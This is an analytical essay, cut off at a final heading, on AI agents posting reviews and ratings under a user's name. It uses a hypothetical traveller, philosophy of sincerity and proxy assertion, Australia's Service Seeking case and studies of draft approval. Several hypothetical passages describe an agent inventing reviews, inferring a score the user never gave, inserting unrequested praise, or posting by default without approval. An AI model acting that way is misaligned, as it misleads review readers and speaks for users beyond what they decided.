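# Should AI agents post ratings and endorsements on a user's behalf?

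## Ratings, reviews and endorsements, and what an agent can do with them

An online rating is a score, usually from one to five stars, that a customer gives to something they have bought or used. Shops, booking sites and app stores collect these scores, often with a few lines of text, and show them to other customers. Until recently a person had to enter them. An AI agent, meaning a language model that acts through software on a user's instructions, can now do this. It can use the user's account on a website to look up what they bought, write a review and publish it under their name.

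A review is a customer's evaluation of a product, service or business, published in a place that collects such evaluations. A score alone counts as a review, because the US regulation on reviews, reprinted on the website CustomsMobile, covers ratings with or without text. A testimonial is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take for the real opinion or experience of someone who has used the product, according to staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that wrote the regulation. Most reviews are not testimonials, but a review becomes one when the business pays for it or features it in its own marketing. Endorsement is the broadest of the three terms. It covers any public sign of approval by which someone lends their name to a product, a person or a claim, including a "like" on a social network or a recommendation of a former colleague, but not a one-star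 review.

Ana is an imaginary traveller whose agent found and booked a hotel for her. She stayed three nights, and the day after she got home, the booking site emailed her to ask for a rating. The room was quiet and the breakfast was good, but the lift was out of order for a whole day, which she mentioned only to the receptionist. If she rated the hotel herself, she would give it four stars. Her four stars on the booking site would be a rating and a review. If the hotel then copied her line about the breakfast onto its home page, the line would be a testimonial there.

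### How one rating reaches a sale

Ana's score affects other people only through a reputation system, the rules and software a platform uses to collect, combine and display ratings.

Platforms first have to collect reviews, and they differ in whom they let post. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, studied 13.8 million reviews from Trustpilot, a site where people review companies. Trustpilot marks a review as verified when it is linked to a confirmed transaction or experience. Anyone can post an unverified review, with fewer checks, and Trustpilot reports flagging roughly 6% of these as fake. Ana's review would be linked to a real booking, which shows that somebody paid for a room but not who wrote the text.

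Next the platform combines the scores, most simply by taking the average. If five earlier guests gave the hotel an average of 4.6, Ana's four stars lower it to 4.5. If 500 guests gave it the same average, her rating doesn't visibly change it.

The platform then uses the result to decide what to show and in what order. Hospitality Today's *AI review automation enters hotel distribution* (2026) describes guest reviews as a key ranking signal for online travel agencies and AI-powered travel search. A hotel with a better score appears higher up, so more people see it. Some of them book, and a few of those leave ratings.

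Readers rely on ratings, reviews and endorsements because they have little else to go on. A hotel, for example, knows far more about its rooms than someone booking online. Surveys cited in *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, found that reviews strongly influence the decisions of around 70% of consumers. Osborne also points to the harm to honest competitors, who lose customers when another business inflates its average rating.

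### What current agents can do

The agents discussed here operate a web browser roughly as a person does. The software sends the current page to a language model, which returns an action, such as clicking a button or typing text. The browser carries out the action, and the software sends the new page back to the model.

In an early account of a booking like Ana's, a writer for the hotel-industry site 10minhotel (2025) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT agent for a place to stay in Rome. The agent searched and narrowed down the options by itself. When the form required personal data, it stopped and asked the writer to enter it.

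Agents have since become much more capable. ChatGPT Work, a later OpenAI product, has its own browser on a remote computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms on sites where the user has an account. The user enters the password in a separate form that the model cannot see, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires. Since 2 December 2026, OpenAI's "dots", assistants that keep working between conversations, have also been able to sign in with saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) notes that the user approves the login once and the dot does not need new approval for each visit. If Ana let her agent sign in to the booking site to reserve the room, it may still be signed in when the request for a rating arrives.

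The other steps are easier. The agent can find the dates and the price in a connected email account, and a language model can easily write a plausible paragraph about a hotel. The sample tasks on OpenAI's help page and Google's equivalent cover bookings, invoices and appointments but not reviews, though a review form works like other web forms.

Whether Ana sees the review before it goes out depends on the product. Google's Gemini can take over tasks in the Chrome browser through a feature called auto browse. At its launch, 9to5Google (2026) reported that users had to press the final button themselves for purchases and social media posts. Google's announcement, *The new era of browsing*, describes a slightly looser rule, under which auto browse either asks for confirmation or hands the step over to the user. Google's help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*,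 adds web forms to the things Gemini "aims to" check with the user before submitting, and makes the user responsible for whatever Gemini does during a task, including its mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers three permission modes in its browser agent, one of which requires the user's approval before every action.

OpenAI instead says ChatGPT Work should ask before taking actions that are hard to reverse or that create a financial, legal, account or other real-world commitment, such as a payment. A hotel rating fits that test badly because Ana can usually edit or delete it, and it commits her to nothing. A careless rating harms other travellers, but a confirmation rule built to protect the user can easily fail to cover that harm. Dots go further because the user can define in advance what dots may do on their own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security,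 and privacy into dots* (2026).

All of this works less smoothly than the product pages suggest. Voorhees (2026) tried ChatGPT Work's cloud browser in August and reports in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* that some sites refused the login. Another site let the agent in only after Voorhees solved several CAPTCHAs (puzzles that sites use to block bots) by hand, but the agent did its job once it was logged in.

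Sites can sometimes detect an agent. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, ChatGPT Work's browser attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, so a site that checks for the signature can identify the source of the visit and admit or block it. But an agent that runs inside the user's own browser, with the user's cookies and passwords, is "basically the user" from the site's side, according to the blog Educated Guesswork. Other travellers see only Ana's name and the star rating unless the site shows that an agent was involved.

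### Five ways of taking part

A review involves an experience, a judgement of it, the words, and the decision to post. One person usually supplies all four, but an agent can take over some of them, which gives five arrangements.

| | Experience | Judgement | Words | Decision to post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated review | User | User | User; the agent corrects the language | User |
| Drafted review | User | User, partly shaped by the agent's draft | Agent | User, after reading the draft |
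| Standing instruction | User, but the agent knows only what left a record | Agent | Agent | User once, in general terms; the agent each time |
| Agent's own assessment | Agent | Agent | Agent | User, or the agent with the user's permission |
| Invented review | Nobody | Nobody; someone picks a score | Agent | Whoever wants the review |

To dictate a review, Ana tells the agent her score and comments, such as "four stars, quiet room, good breakfast, lift broken all Tuesday". The agent tidies the grammar, finds the form and fills it in. Something similar already exists for private feedback. *Prototyping Consumer‑Authorized Agents* describes an agent that Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, worked on with Genesys, a customer-service software company. The agent accepts a remark such as "Tell AcmeShop their packaging was hard to recycle", sorts it into the fields that the receiving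 company's system expects, asks the customer for missing details and delivers the result. The complaint goes only to the company, but the same steps would work for a public review. Asking for missing details is the step worth copying, because if Ana forgets to give a score, an agent that asks for one leaves the judgement with her.

An agent drafting a review starts with less from the user. Ana says that the hotel was nice apart from the lift, the agent writes eighty words, and she reads and approves them. The agent has chosen the words, and in doing so has made a little of the judgement. "A small hiccup with the lift" and "no lift for an entire day" describe the same fault, but a reader with a bad knee would book after reading the first and not the second. If Ana didn't mention a star rating and the agent's draft proposes five, she may well leave it unchanged.

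With a standing instruction, Ana doesn't approve each rating. Some months ago she told the agent to rate everything she buys. The News International reported in *ChatGPT Work can log into websites to complete tasks for you* (2026) that ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks can start when a new Gmail message arrives. An email from the booking site could therefore prompt the agent to post a rating, provided that Ana's settings let it post without asking. The agent finds a confirmation for three nights and no complaint in her inbox, so it posts five stars. Ana did stay at the hotel, but her experience there didn't affect the score, because she told only the receptionist about the lift.

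The agent also dealt with the hotel itself. Suppose it found a city tax that appeared only on the last page of the checkout, and got an answer to a question about late arrival within twenty minutes. A rating of those things is the agent's own assessment, and its basis is real but narrow, since the agent didn't stay in the room. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, present a platform for ratings of this sort called Cairn, where agents look up a data source, service or tool before using it and submit a rating backed by evidence afterwards. Cairn's users expect the rater to be software, whereas a traveller who sees five stars next to Ana's name on a booking site will assume that a guest liked the room.

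An invented review reports an experience that nobody had. For example, Ana's cousin runs a guesthouse across the street, and Ana tells the agent to give it five stars and describe a lovely weekend there. A harder case can arise when the agent drafts a review of Ana's real hotel stay and adds that the staff went out of their way to help. Ana never said this, but hotel reviews often contain such a line, so a language model readily produces one. If she skims the draft and approves it, most of her review is true and one sentence is invented. The five labels therefore fit the parts of a post better than the whole, and an agent needs to check more than whether its user really stayed at the hotel.

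### Ana and the people who read her review

Ana's name is on the review, so it matters whether she asked her agent for it, whether she saw it, and whether it would embarrass her. But a review exists for people who had no part in that conversation. *How AI bots are deceiving travelers*, a travel column, describes an engineer named Kishore Bitra who chose a hotel in Hershey, Pennsylvania, after reading detailed praise of its "upscale" amenities and "attentive" service. He found a broken air conditioner and dirty sheets, and then noticed that the reviews had all been posted in the same week. Whoever posted them may have been content with the wording, but Bitra had no say in it and paid for the room.

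The question is therefore when a rating, review or other endorsement posted by an agent in a user's name gives readers the information they think they are getting, and what the agent has to ask, disclose or refuse to ensure that it does. A post can inform readers well without the user's permission, or mislead them with it. If Ana's agent posts her honest four-star rating after she has told it to stay off review sites, readers get good information but Ana has a grievance. If she asks it to post a review of a lovely weekend at her cousin's guesthouse that never happened, and it does, the next guest books a room because of an invented stay.

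## What makes a review authentic

An authentic review is what it appears to be. A four-star hotel review under Ana's name appears to come from a real person who stayed at the hotel, made up her own mind, wrote what she thinks and has no hidden reason to praise it. Any one of these can be false while the rest are true, so authenticity has five separate conditions: existence, experience, judgement, sincerity and disclosure.

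### Five conditions

Existence requires a different real person behind each reviewer. Ana can use a pseudonym, since readers don't need her surname, but she can't post again from a second account. Suppose she posts her four-star review and then posts it again as "Marta K.", a guest she made up. Marta's review describes Ana's real stay and honest opinion, and nobody paid for it, but readers now count two guests where there was one. If five earlier guests gave an average of 4.6, the two reviews lower the hotel's average to 4.4, while Ana's alone would have lowered it to 4.5.

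Experience means that the reviewer has used the thing under review. Ana's brother Luis has never been to the hotel, but he judges from her photographs that it is good and sincerely gives it four stars. He may well be right, but readers will assume he stayed there. The philosopher Dilip Ninan points out in *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates* (2024) that when someone calls a crème caramel delicious, listeners normally assume the speaker has tasted it. A speaker who is relying on hearsay should say so. Listeners make no such definite assumption when someone says the dessert contains cardamom. "Hilarious" and "fun" work like "delicious", as do "quiet" and "comfortable" in a hotel review, so Luis can mislead travellers even if everything he writes is true.

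The judgement condition requires reviewers to reach the verdict from their own experience. Suppose Ana would have given a hotel four stars based on her stay, but she sees that 500 guests gave it an average of 4.6, decides that such a popular hotel must be excellent, and posts five. She did stay there, and she believes what she posts, but her rating only repeats what other guests have already told readers. Kant argued in *The Critique of Judgement* that people must judge beauty for themselves. If a hundred people praise a poem, a reader may doubt their own taste, but they still can't judge the poem beautiful because others praised it.

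According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Testimony* (2024), philosophers called "pessimists" deny that we can legitimately form aesthetic judgements on someone else's word, while "optimists" think we sometimes can. Philosophers also disagree about whether an aesthetic judgement is a belief, which Luis has, or a state of appreciation, which he can't reach without staying at the hotel. Travellers don't need to settle either question, because they use ratings to count independent verdicts. Even if Ana is entitled to believe the 500 guests, she shouldn't add their opinion to the count a second time.

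A reviewer is sincere if they say what they take themselves to think. Ana is insincere if she thinks the hotel deserves four stars but gives it five because the receptionist was kind. The wording "take themselves to think" comes from Moran (2005), in *Problems of Sincerity*, and allows for self-deception. If Ana has persuaded herself that the broken lift didn't bother her, her glowing review is sincere, though it may be inaccurate. In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) treated accuracy and sincerity as separate virtues. Accuracy means weighing the evidence carefully before believing something, and sincerity means telling others what one really believes. An authentic review can therefore contain honest mistakes, such as the wrong day for the broken lift.

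Disclosure requires the reviewer to reveal any stake that could bias them. Suppose the hotel gave Ana a free dinner for posting a review, good or bad. She gives the four stars she would have given anyway and doesn't mention the dinner. Her review is honest, but readers can't know that the dinner didn't affect her rating, and they would want to consider it when judging her review.

Bazaarvoice, a company that collects and checks reviews for more than 13,000 brands and retailers, uses a similar definition. In its *Authenticity Policy*, it asks for a real person, an honest opinion, real experience of the product and disclosure of anything that might bias the reviewer. It doesn't list judgement as a separate condition, but it bars reviews by people who were "coached or coerced" into a particular point of view. An AI agent is more likely to interfere with the user's judgement than with the other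 four conditions.

### The argument from experience

Bazaarvoice sees AI as a tool that both honest and dishonest people can use. In *Human experience meets AI assistance*, Debbarma (2025) explains the company's view that a review is authentic if it comes from a real user with real experience, and fraudulent if its purpose is to mislead. The article gives three examples of harmless help: finding words for a customer who can't, helping a customer write in a foreign language, and turning a busy parent's bullet points into a review.

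1. Readers use a review to find out what happened to a customer and what the customer thought of it.
2. Neither of these depends on who chose the words.
3. A language model that helps with a review changes only the words.
4. So the review is as authentic as it would have been without the model.

Premise 2 is plausible for reviews, though it fails for some other kinds of writing. The Bullshit Machines' *Authenticity*, a lesson in an online course about language models, warns that passing off a machine's words as one's own undermines an apology. According to Moran, we may see from someone's face that they are sorry and still want to hear them say it, because by saying it they own up to the remorse and address it to us. Travellers only want information about the lift from Ana, and they can learn that as well from a model's sentence as from hers.

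Premise 3 depends on how people use AI tools. Bazaarvoice's *Research* (2026), based on a survey of more than 1,300 adults and a smaller follow-up, reports that 23% of people who write reviews said they use AI for it at least sometimes. Of those who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, 83% said they write the whole review first and use the chatbot only for grammar and tone. If they describe their habits correctly, premise 3 holds for most of them. But 53% said they give the AI their own notes or bullet points, and turning notes into a review takes more than correcting grammar. Bazaarvoice also has a commercial interest, since it sells an AI feature meant to get shoppers to write longer reviews.

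Bazaarvoice doesn't apply this argument consistently. Its moderators also reject text that is "devoid of the human tone and voice", according to Debbarma. If only the experience matters, tone should be irrelevant, and this rule could easily exclude someone who writes in a foreign language and uses a model to smooth their sentences. The company could defend the rule by treating a flat tone as a sign of fraud. But Debbarma also warns that AI detectors can't always distinguish fraud from honest help, and only 16% of the shoppers Bazaarvoice surveyed were very confident that they could recognise an AI-written review.

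A better defence of the rule is that when AI erases a reviewer's voice, it can also remove information that readers need. Among people who use AI for reviews, 44% told Bazaarvoice that it erases their voice. "I dragged my suitcase up four floors" is more useful to a traveller than "there were minor maintenance issues". But accepting this defence means accepting that a change of wording can do harm. Google went further in a policy for product reviews supplied by shops, which barred any review "primarily generated" by AI. Read literally, that policy excludes the busy parent's review even if every word is true.

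### The argument from selection

The opposing argument attacks premise 3. It says that a model writing a review usually changes more than the words.

1. Three nights in a hotel contain far more than fits into a review, so somebody has to choose what to mention.
2. Choosing what to mention means deciding what matters and how much, which is part of judging.
3. An agent that writes from a few notes, or from a booking record, makes some of these choices.
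4. So the agent has done part of the judging, and to that extent the review is not the customer's own.

Bazaarvoice's practice supports premise 2. Bazaarvoice doesn't use AI to write reviews on behalf of consumers, and it avoids asking shoppers leading questions because these might influence their opinions. If a question like "Were the staff friendly?" can influence a review, an AI-written paragraph about friendly staff can influence it more.

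Van Woudenberg, Ranalli and Bracker (2024) argue in *Authorship and ChatGPT* that ChatGPT is not an author because it can't assert or promise and has no knowledge, beliefs or intentions. If they are right, it is misleading to say that Ana's agent has judged the hotel. But that doesn't make the review more authentic, because readers assume that a guest decided what was worth mentioning, and if Ana didn't decide and the agent can't judge, nobody did.

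A more promising reply is that Ana reads the draft before it goes out and so adopts the agent's choices. Whether her approval makes the post her own statement is a separate question, but reading the draft does let her judge what it says. It helps less with what the draft leaves out. She'll probably notice if it calls her quiet room noisy, but she may not notice if it omits the lift, especially a week after the trip.

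### Testing both arguments

Suppose Ana tells her agent "four stars, good breakfast, lift broken all Tuesday". The agent writes this up and adds "quiet rooms", a phrase from the hotel's website. Ana, whose room happened to be quiet, skims the draft and approves it.

This review passes Debbarma's test. Ana is a real guest, nobody meant to mislead anyone, and the added phrase is true of her room. But the agent added a claim rather than just changing her wording, and the claim gives travellers no evidence because the agent would have written it even if Ana's room had been above a nightclub. Travellers think a guest has confirmed the hotel's advertising, when the agent has only repeated it. If ten guests' agents do this, the hotel gets ten apparent confirmations from one line on its website.

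Ninan's contrast between "delicious" and "contains cardamom" suggests which details an agent can add to a review. It could add from the hotel's website that breakfast ends at half past ten, because readers won't infer much about how Ana knows. It shouldn't add "quiet" or "comfortable" unless she has said so, because these words imply that she is reporting her own experience. It can ask her "How was the room?", which doesn't suggest a particular answer. If the draft does include "quiet", the problem mostly disappears when Ana reads it carefully and keeps the word because she remembers that her room was quiet, even though she hadn't thought it worth mentioning. She would have deleted the word after a noisy night.

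Translation is an easier case. If Ana writes her review in Spanish and the agent puts it into English, every claim in it is hers, and the result is authentic under both arguments. The agent can still change her judgement by accident. If she calls the breakfast "correcto", she means it was adequate, and translating the word as "excellent" would overstate her opinion. Bazaarvoice requires sites to disclose that a review is a translation and how they translated it, which helps readers allow for such errors.

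The argument from experience is most convincing for people who can't type. Tomás can't use his hands, so he dictates his reviews and an agent writes them down. Software produces every character of the text, but Tomás supplies the experience, the judgement and most of the words. A ban on machine-produced text would exclude him without benefiting readers.

If Tomás also finds it hard to speak and can only answer yes or no, the argument from selection starts to matter, because the agent decides which points he gets to judge. If it asks only about the room, the breakfast and the staff, he has no way to tell it about the lift. The agent can reduce this risk by asking early on whether anything went wrong. Before posting, it can read the review back and ask whether anything is missing.

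### A score that Ana never gave

In the hardest case, Ana tells her agent nothing about the hotel and the agent works out her score. It could do this from her preferences alone, before she even arrives. She likes quiet rooms and good breakfasts, and the hotel has both, so she would give it four stars. Kant would object that someone who likes every ingredient in a dish will still taste it before judging it.

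Ana's messages are better evidence. During the trip she wrote to her sister that she was sleeping well, the breakfast was good, and the hotel was nice but she had stayed in better ones. The agent reads this and posts four stars, which is what she would have given. According to the argument from experience, nothing is wrong with this review, because Ana is a real guest and the score matches her opinion.

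Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* distinguishes between learning what someone believes because they tell us and working it out from what they say and do. Only a person who tells us takes responsibility for what we then believe, and Moran argues that their statement gives us a reason to believe it because they accept that responsibility. Accepting it also shows listeners that the speaker has thought about the matter and can be expected to explain it. Ana's messages reveal roughly what she thinks of the hotel, but she wrote them to her sister, and she hasn't told any traveller that it deserves four stars. The agent worked out her opinion and published it as her statement. The score is correct but not sincere, because sincerity depends on what a person means to say, and Ana hasn't said anything to travellers.

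Critics of this view doubt that responsibility adds anything to what a listener learns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes Evelyn, who overhears your friend telling you that the ice cream shop is open. The friend gave an assurance only to you, yet Evelyn's belief seems as well supported as yours. Similarly, a traveller who read Ana's messages might learn as much as from a review. The traveller might even learn more, since people can be franker with their sisters than in public, and Moran accepts that a sincere statement is only as reliable as the speaker's self-knowledge.

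Sincerity isn't always necessary for learning either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a teacher who rejects evolution but teaches it from the textbooks. Her pupils seem to gain knowledge from statements she doesn't believe. But her lessons are based on textbooks, while a guest's verdict is based only on the guest's own judgment. If Ana has never settled on a score, there is nothing to check the agent's guess against.

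These objections show that an inferred score can be informative, but not that it is Ana's review. If it were labelled "estimated from a guest's messages", travellers would know what they were getting. Posting it under her name alone leads them to believe that she has weighed up the hotel and stands by the result, when she has done neither.

### Which conditions each arrangement meets

An agent may change the wording of a review as long as the meaning stays the same. The argument from experience supports this only when the claims and the score come from the customer. The five ways of taking part differ in how far they meet that requirement.

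| | Existence | Experience | Judgement | Sincerity | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated review | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the user is honest | Yes, if the user mentions any stake |
| Drafted review | Yes | Yes, for claims the user made or checked | Partly | Yes, for claims the user read and agrees with | Yes, if the user mentions any stake |
| Standing instruction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if the agent knows of the stake |
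| Agent's own assessment | No, the reviewer is software | Only of what the agent dealt with | Not the user's | Doubtful | Depends on who runs the agent |
| Invented review | Sometimes | No | No | No | Usually not |

A drafted review can come close to a dictated one. If Ana chooses the score, lists what she wants to mention and reads the draft carefully, the review contains little of the agent's judgement. If she says only that the hotel was nice, the agent has to supply most of the review.

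A standing instruction fails on judgement and sincerity because Ana never gave the agent her opinion. The agent may also miss gifts it should disclose, since a free dinner offered at the reception desk may leave no trace in her email. It can easily fix both problems by asking her for a score, a sentence about the stay and a list of any gifts from the hotel, then posting a dictated review.

These conditions describe a human customer, so the agent's own assessment fits them badly. If the agent labels its rating as a report on the checkout and how quickly the hotel replied, readers won't assume that a guest wrote it, as they would if it appeared under Ana's name.

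The invented review of Ana's cousin's guesthouse meets only the existence condition, because the stay never happened and the review doesn't disclose that the owner is family. Better wording wouldn't fix either problem. If Ana's review of the hotel where she did stay contains one invented sentence about helpful staff, the agent can delete that sentence and keep the rest.

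## When a post made by an agent counts as the user's own statement

If Ana approves a review that her agent drafted, it can be her own statement even though she neither wrote nor posted it. Similarly, when a president's spokesperson reads out a speechwriter's text, journalists report it as the president's statement. But Ana has to contribute something, and an instruction to her agent may not be enough.

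### The roles behind a single sentence

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Goffman (1981) distinguished three roles in speaking. The animator produces the words, the author selects the sentiments and the words that express them, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish. People usually assume that one person fills all three roles, but three different people can. In Goffman's example, an interpreter translates a speech that somebody else wrote for the speaker, and the speaker is the one committed to what it says.

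If Ana dictates her review, the agent is only what Goffman calls the animator, the one who delivers the words. If the agent drafts the review from her notes, they share the role of author, because Goffman's author chooses both what to express and how to word it. In both cases, travellers will take Ana to be the principal, the person whose position the review states, because her name is on it.

Goffman describes the principal as the person whose beliefs the words express and whom they commit. Words normally do both, but when an agent writes them, they may do only one. Suppose Ana has told her agent to rate everything she buys, and the agent gives a hotel one star because of a billing error the hotel had already corrected. The hotel can fairly complain to Ana, who set the agent to work. But the rating doesn't express her opinion of the hotel, because she has never considered the matter. She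 can truthfully say "that is my review" only if it expresses her opinion and she has adopted it as her statement.

### Spokespeople, ghostwriters and agents

In *Proxy Assertion*, the philosopher Ludwig explains how one person can make a statement through another. In 2017 Kevin Lewis, a spokesperson for Barack Obama, denied that Obama had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. The denial committed Obama as if he had made it himself, even if he was asleep at the time. For this to work, Obama had to authorise Lewis to speak for him, and the audience had to understand how spokespeople work and know that Lewis was one.

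The sincerity of a statement made on someone's behalf depends on the principal. If Richard Nixon's spokesperson passes on a denial that both men know to be false, Ludwig holds Nixon responsible for the lie. The spokesperson only has to believe that he is saying what Nixon wants said. On this account, it matters little whether a language model has beliefs of its own, as long as Ana has an opinion for it to pass on.

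Ana's agent meets the first of Ludwig's requirements if she has authorised it, but it usually fails the second, because travellers on a booking site don't know that an agent is involved. When the agent writes "I slept well" from Ana's account, readers take "I" to mean Ana, whereas if Lewis had said "I never ordered surveillance", listeners would have thought he meant himself.

The agent is therefore closer to a ghostwriter, whose readers may not know that anyone helped. A ghostwritten memoir becomes the named person's statement when that person reads it and lets it be published as their own. An agent can publish the text as well as write it, so a post can easily go out without this step. A label such as "posted by Ana's agent" would let travellers know about the arrangement, making the agent more like a spokesperson, but Ana would still need an opinion for the agent to report.

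Spokespeople often choose their own words, and Ludwig credits the principal only with the gist of what they say. The principal can disavow details that go beyond what he or she intended. Suppose Ana says "four stars, nice apart from the lift", and the agent posts an eighty-word review that she never sees. The score and the complaint about the lift are hers, but she could fairly disown a sentence about the generous breakfast. Reporters at a press conference can ask whether the president really holds a view, but travellers reading Ana's review can't tell which sentences she would stand behind.

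### Four degrees of approval

Approving each text means that Ana reads the finished review and tells the agent to post it. If she agrees with it, she can truthfully call it her review, just as a politician can call a speechwriter's text "my speech". This is true even if she changes nothing, but she has to read the review first, because pressing "approve" on an unread draft only gives the agent permission to post it.

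When Ana approves each score, she chooses the number of stars and leaves the rest to the agent. If the agent posts only the stars, the rating is hers because she has approved everything that readers see. If it adds a paragraph, only the rating is hers, because the agent has to guess why she chose it. Four stars could reflect a broken lift, a thin mattress or a high price.

With a standing instruction, Ana approves the activity but not the individual posts, so she couldn't truthfully call any of them her review. This changes somewhat if the instruction contains the judgement. Suppose she tells the agent to give one star for delivery to any seller whose parcel arrives more than a week late. She has already decided how bad that is, and the agent only has to compare two dates. That rating is close to being hers, as long as the site shows that it concerns delivery. She might still disown it if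 a flood delayed the parcel and she hadn't considered that possibility when she made the rule.

Under approval by silence, the agent sends Ana a draft and posts it unless she objects by a deadline. Ludwig allows that silence can sometimes count as endorsement, even when a spokesperson has said more than they were authorised to say. But it must be clear that the principal knows about the statement and has had a chance to disavow it. Ana can reasonably call the review hers if she has read the draft, understands that it will go out on Friday and does nothing, but not if the message is still unopened on Friday.

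She can also adopt a review later. If she finds a five-star rating her agent posted in March, considers it and decides it's right, it becomes hers from then on. As Ludwig says of late endorsements, this doesn't mean she intended it all along. Travellers who booked in April, before she had considered it, relied on an opinion she hadn't formed.

### The Service Seeking case

The Australian company Service Seeking has already tried approval by silence on a large scale. It ran a website and app where people could get quotes from gardeners, builders, cleaners and other businesses. Each business's profile showed its reviews and overall star rating, and visitors could filter for businesses with five stars.

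In July 2016, Service Seeking introduced a feature called Fast Feedback. After finishing a job, a business could select ready-made statements about its own work, such as "on time" or "to a professional standard", and could also give itself a star rating. Service Seeking emailed the resulting review to the customer with two buttons, "I agree" and "I'll write my own review". If the customer used neither and didn't otherwise dispute the review, Service Seeking published it 72 to 96 hours later, even if the customer had never opened the email.

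According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Service Seeking Pty Ltd* (2020), Service Seeking published 21,939 reviews that businesses had compiled in this way. Customers had clicked "I agree" for only about a fifth of them. The other 17,531 went up by default and made up roughly a fifth of all reviews published on the site over about the same period.

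The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, wrote to Service Seeking in March 2018. The company kept the system but changed the format. The first version presented the reviews in the first person above a customer's name. In the last version, a review might begin "Axolotl Electrical reported the job was completed on time", which, read literally, is a business describing its own work. Justice Jackson found that even this version misled people, although he thought the point less clear than for the earlier ones. The text still appeared beneath a star rating, under the heading "Reviews" and among real customers' reviews. He reasoned that someone looking for an electrician to fix a light switch would skim many of the reviews rather than read them all closely.

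The ACCC started proceedings against Service Seeking in December 2018, according to its *Service Seeking to pay penalty for misleading online customer reviews*. The company had stopped creating Fast Feedback reviews a couple of weeks earlier, but it left the unapproved ones up until May 2019, two months after admitting that they broke the law. In July 2020 the court ordered it to pay A$600,000, slightly more than its profit for the year to June 2019. The parties had proposed A$800,000, less a discount for cooperation. The court also barred the company for three years from publishing a review without the express written consent of the named reviewer or the customer who received the service.

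Justice Jackson called the conduct deliberate. He considered it common knowledge that people ignore emails or leave them unopened, so the system's designers must have known that it would publish many reviews that customers hadn't given. The same reasoning applies to an agent that posts unless Ana stops it. Its designers also know that she'll miss some messages, and travellers also assume that a guest chose the star rating. Because people skim, a small note saying that software wrote the review could fail just as Service Seeking's new wording did.

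Fast Feedback let businesses rate themselves, and the judge readily inferred that most had raised their averages that way. Ana's agent doesn't have the same motive to inflate the score, because it works for her and gains nothing if the hotel looks good. She may also have chosen the arrangement, whereas Service Seeking's customers had only asked for a quote. An agent's unapproved reviews should therefore be less biased than Fast Feedback's, and some will match what the user thinks. Approval by silence is less harmful in Ana's case, but an unopened email is equally poor evidence of her opinion.

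Even if an agent posts only when it can see that Ana has opened the draft, her silence doesn't assure travellers that she decided to post it, because she may have opened it without reading it. With the draft open, pressing "post" would take her only one tap.

### How carefully people check drafts

In Service Seeking, the court found that only the reviews published by default were false testimonials. It didn't treat a review as false if the customer had clicked "I agree", even though the business had drafted the review. Whether such a click shows what the customer thinks depends on how carefully people check drafts before approving them.

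*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers asked 1,501 British adults for their views on three political proposals each. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A language model then wrote a paragraph based on one of these three inputs, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion.

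Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and most edits were small. They preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and just over half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better. Leaving a good draft alone isn't careless, so these figures alone don't show that anyone failed to check.

About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. On scales of 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their political views look more extreme, yet many approved text that did.

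The effect depended on how much the writer gave the model to work with. Across the 20 qualities that readers scored on such scales, the average shift was 10.5 points when the model had only the numerical rating, 10.2 when it had bullet points, and 4.8 when it rewrote the writer's full paragraph. An agent that turns Ana's four stars into eighty words also has only a rating to work from, and she will probably correct little of what it gets wrong when she approves the post.

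In a follow-up with 669 new writers, those who had to acknowledge a warning were no more likely to edit the text than those who saw none. The warning described ways AI can change how writers come across, for example by making their opinions seem more extreme. A pop-up telling Ana to check her review carefully may therefore achieve very little.

These participants were writing about politics for a study, with little at stake, and they used models from 2025. The shifts were in readers' impressions, which are harder for a writer to notice than a factual mistake. Ana would probably spot a swimming pool that the hotel doesn't have, but she is less likely to notice that "fine" has become "lovely". The participants, though, had just written out their own views and could compare the draft with them, while Ana may be reading her draft on a phone a week after the trip.

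People approve drafts readily in other settings too. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for faults in a shopping chatbot, using an AI tool that drafted their reports. They often accepted the drafts with little change. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that authors made substantially fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts of scientific papers, although those with doctorates edited them more. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), participants who relied heavily on AI drafts and often made only small edits still reported a sense of ownership. If Ana sincerely says "that is my review", she may be reporting this feeling rather than remembering that she checked the text.

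Health professionals behave differently. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 of them at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the replies AI drafted to patients. The AI also drafted replies to the many messages that nobody answered, so the unused drafts weren't necessarily read and rejected. But *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots nearly always needed to edit AI drafts before sending them. A doctor knows the subject and answers to the patient for mistakes. Ana knows her stay equally well, but she'll probably never hear about it if her review misleads a stranger.

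### Letters, payments and verdicts

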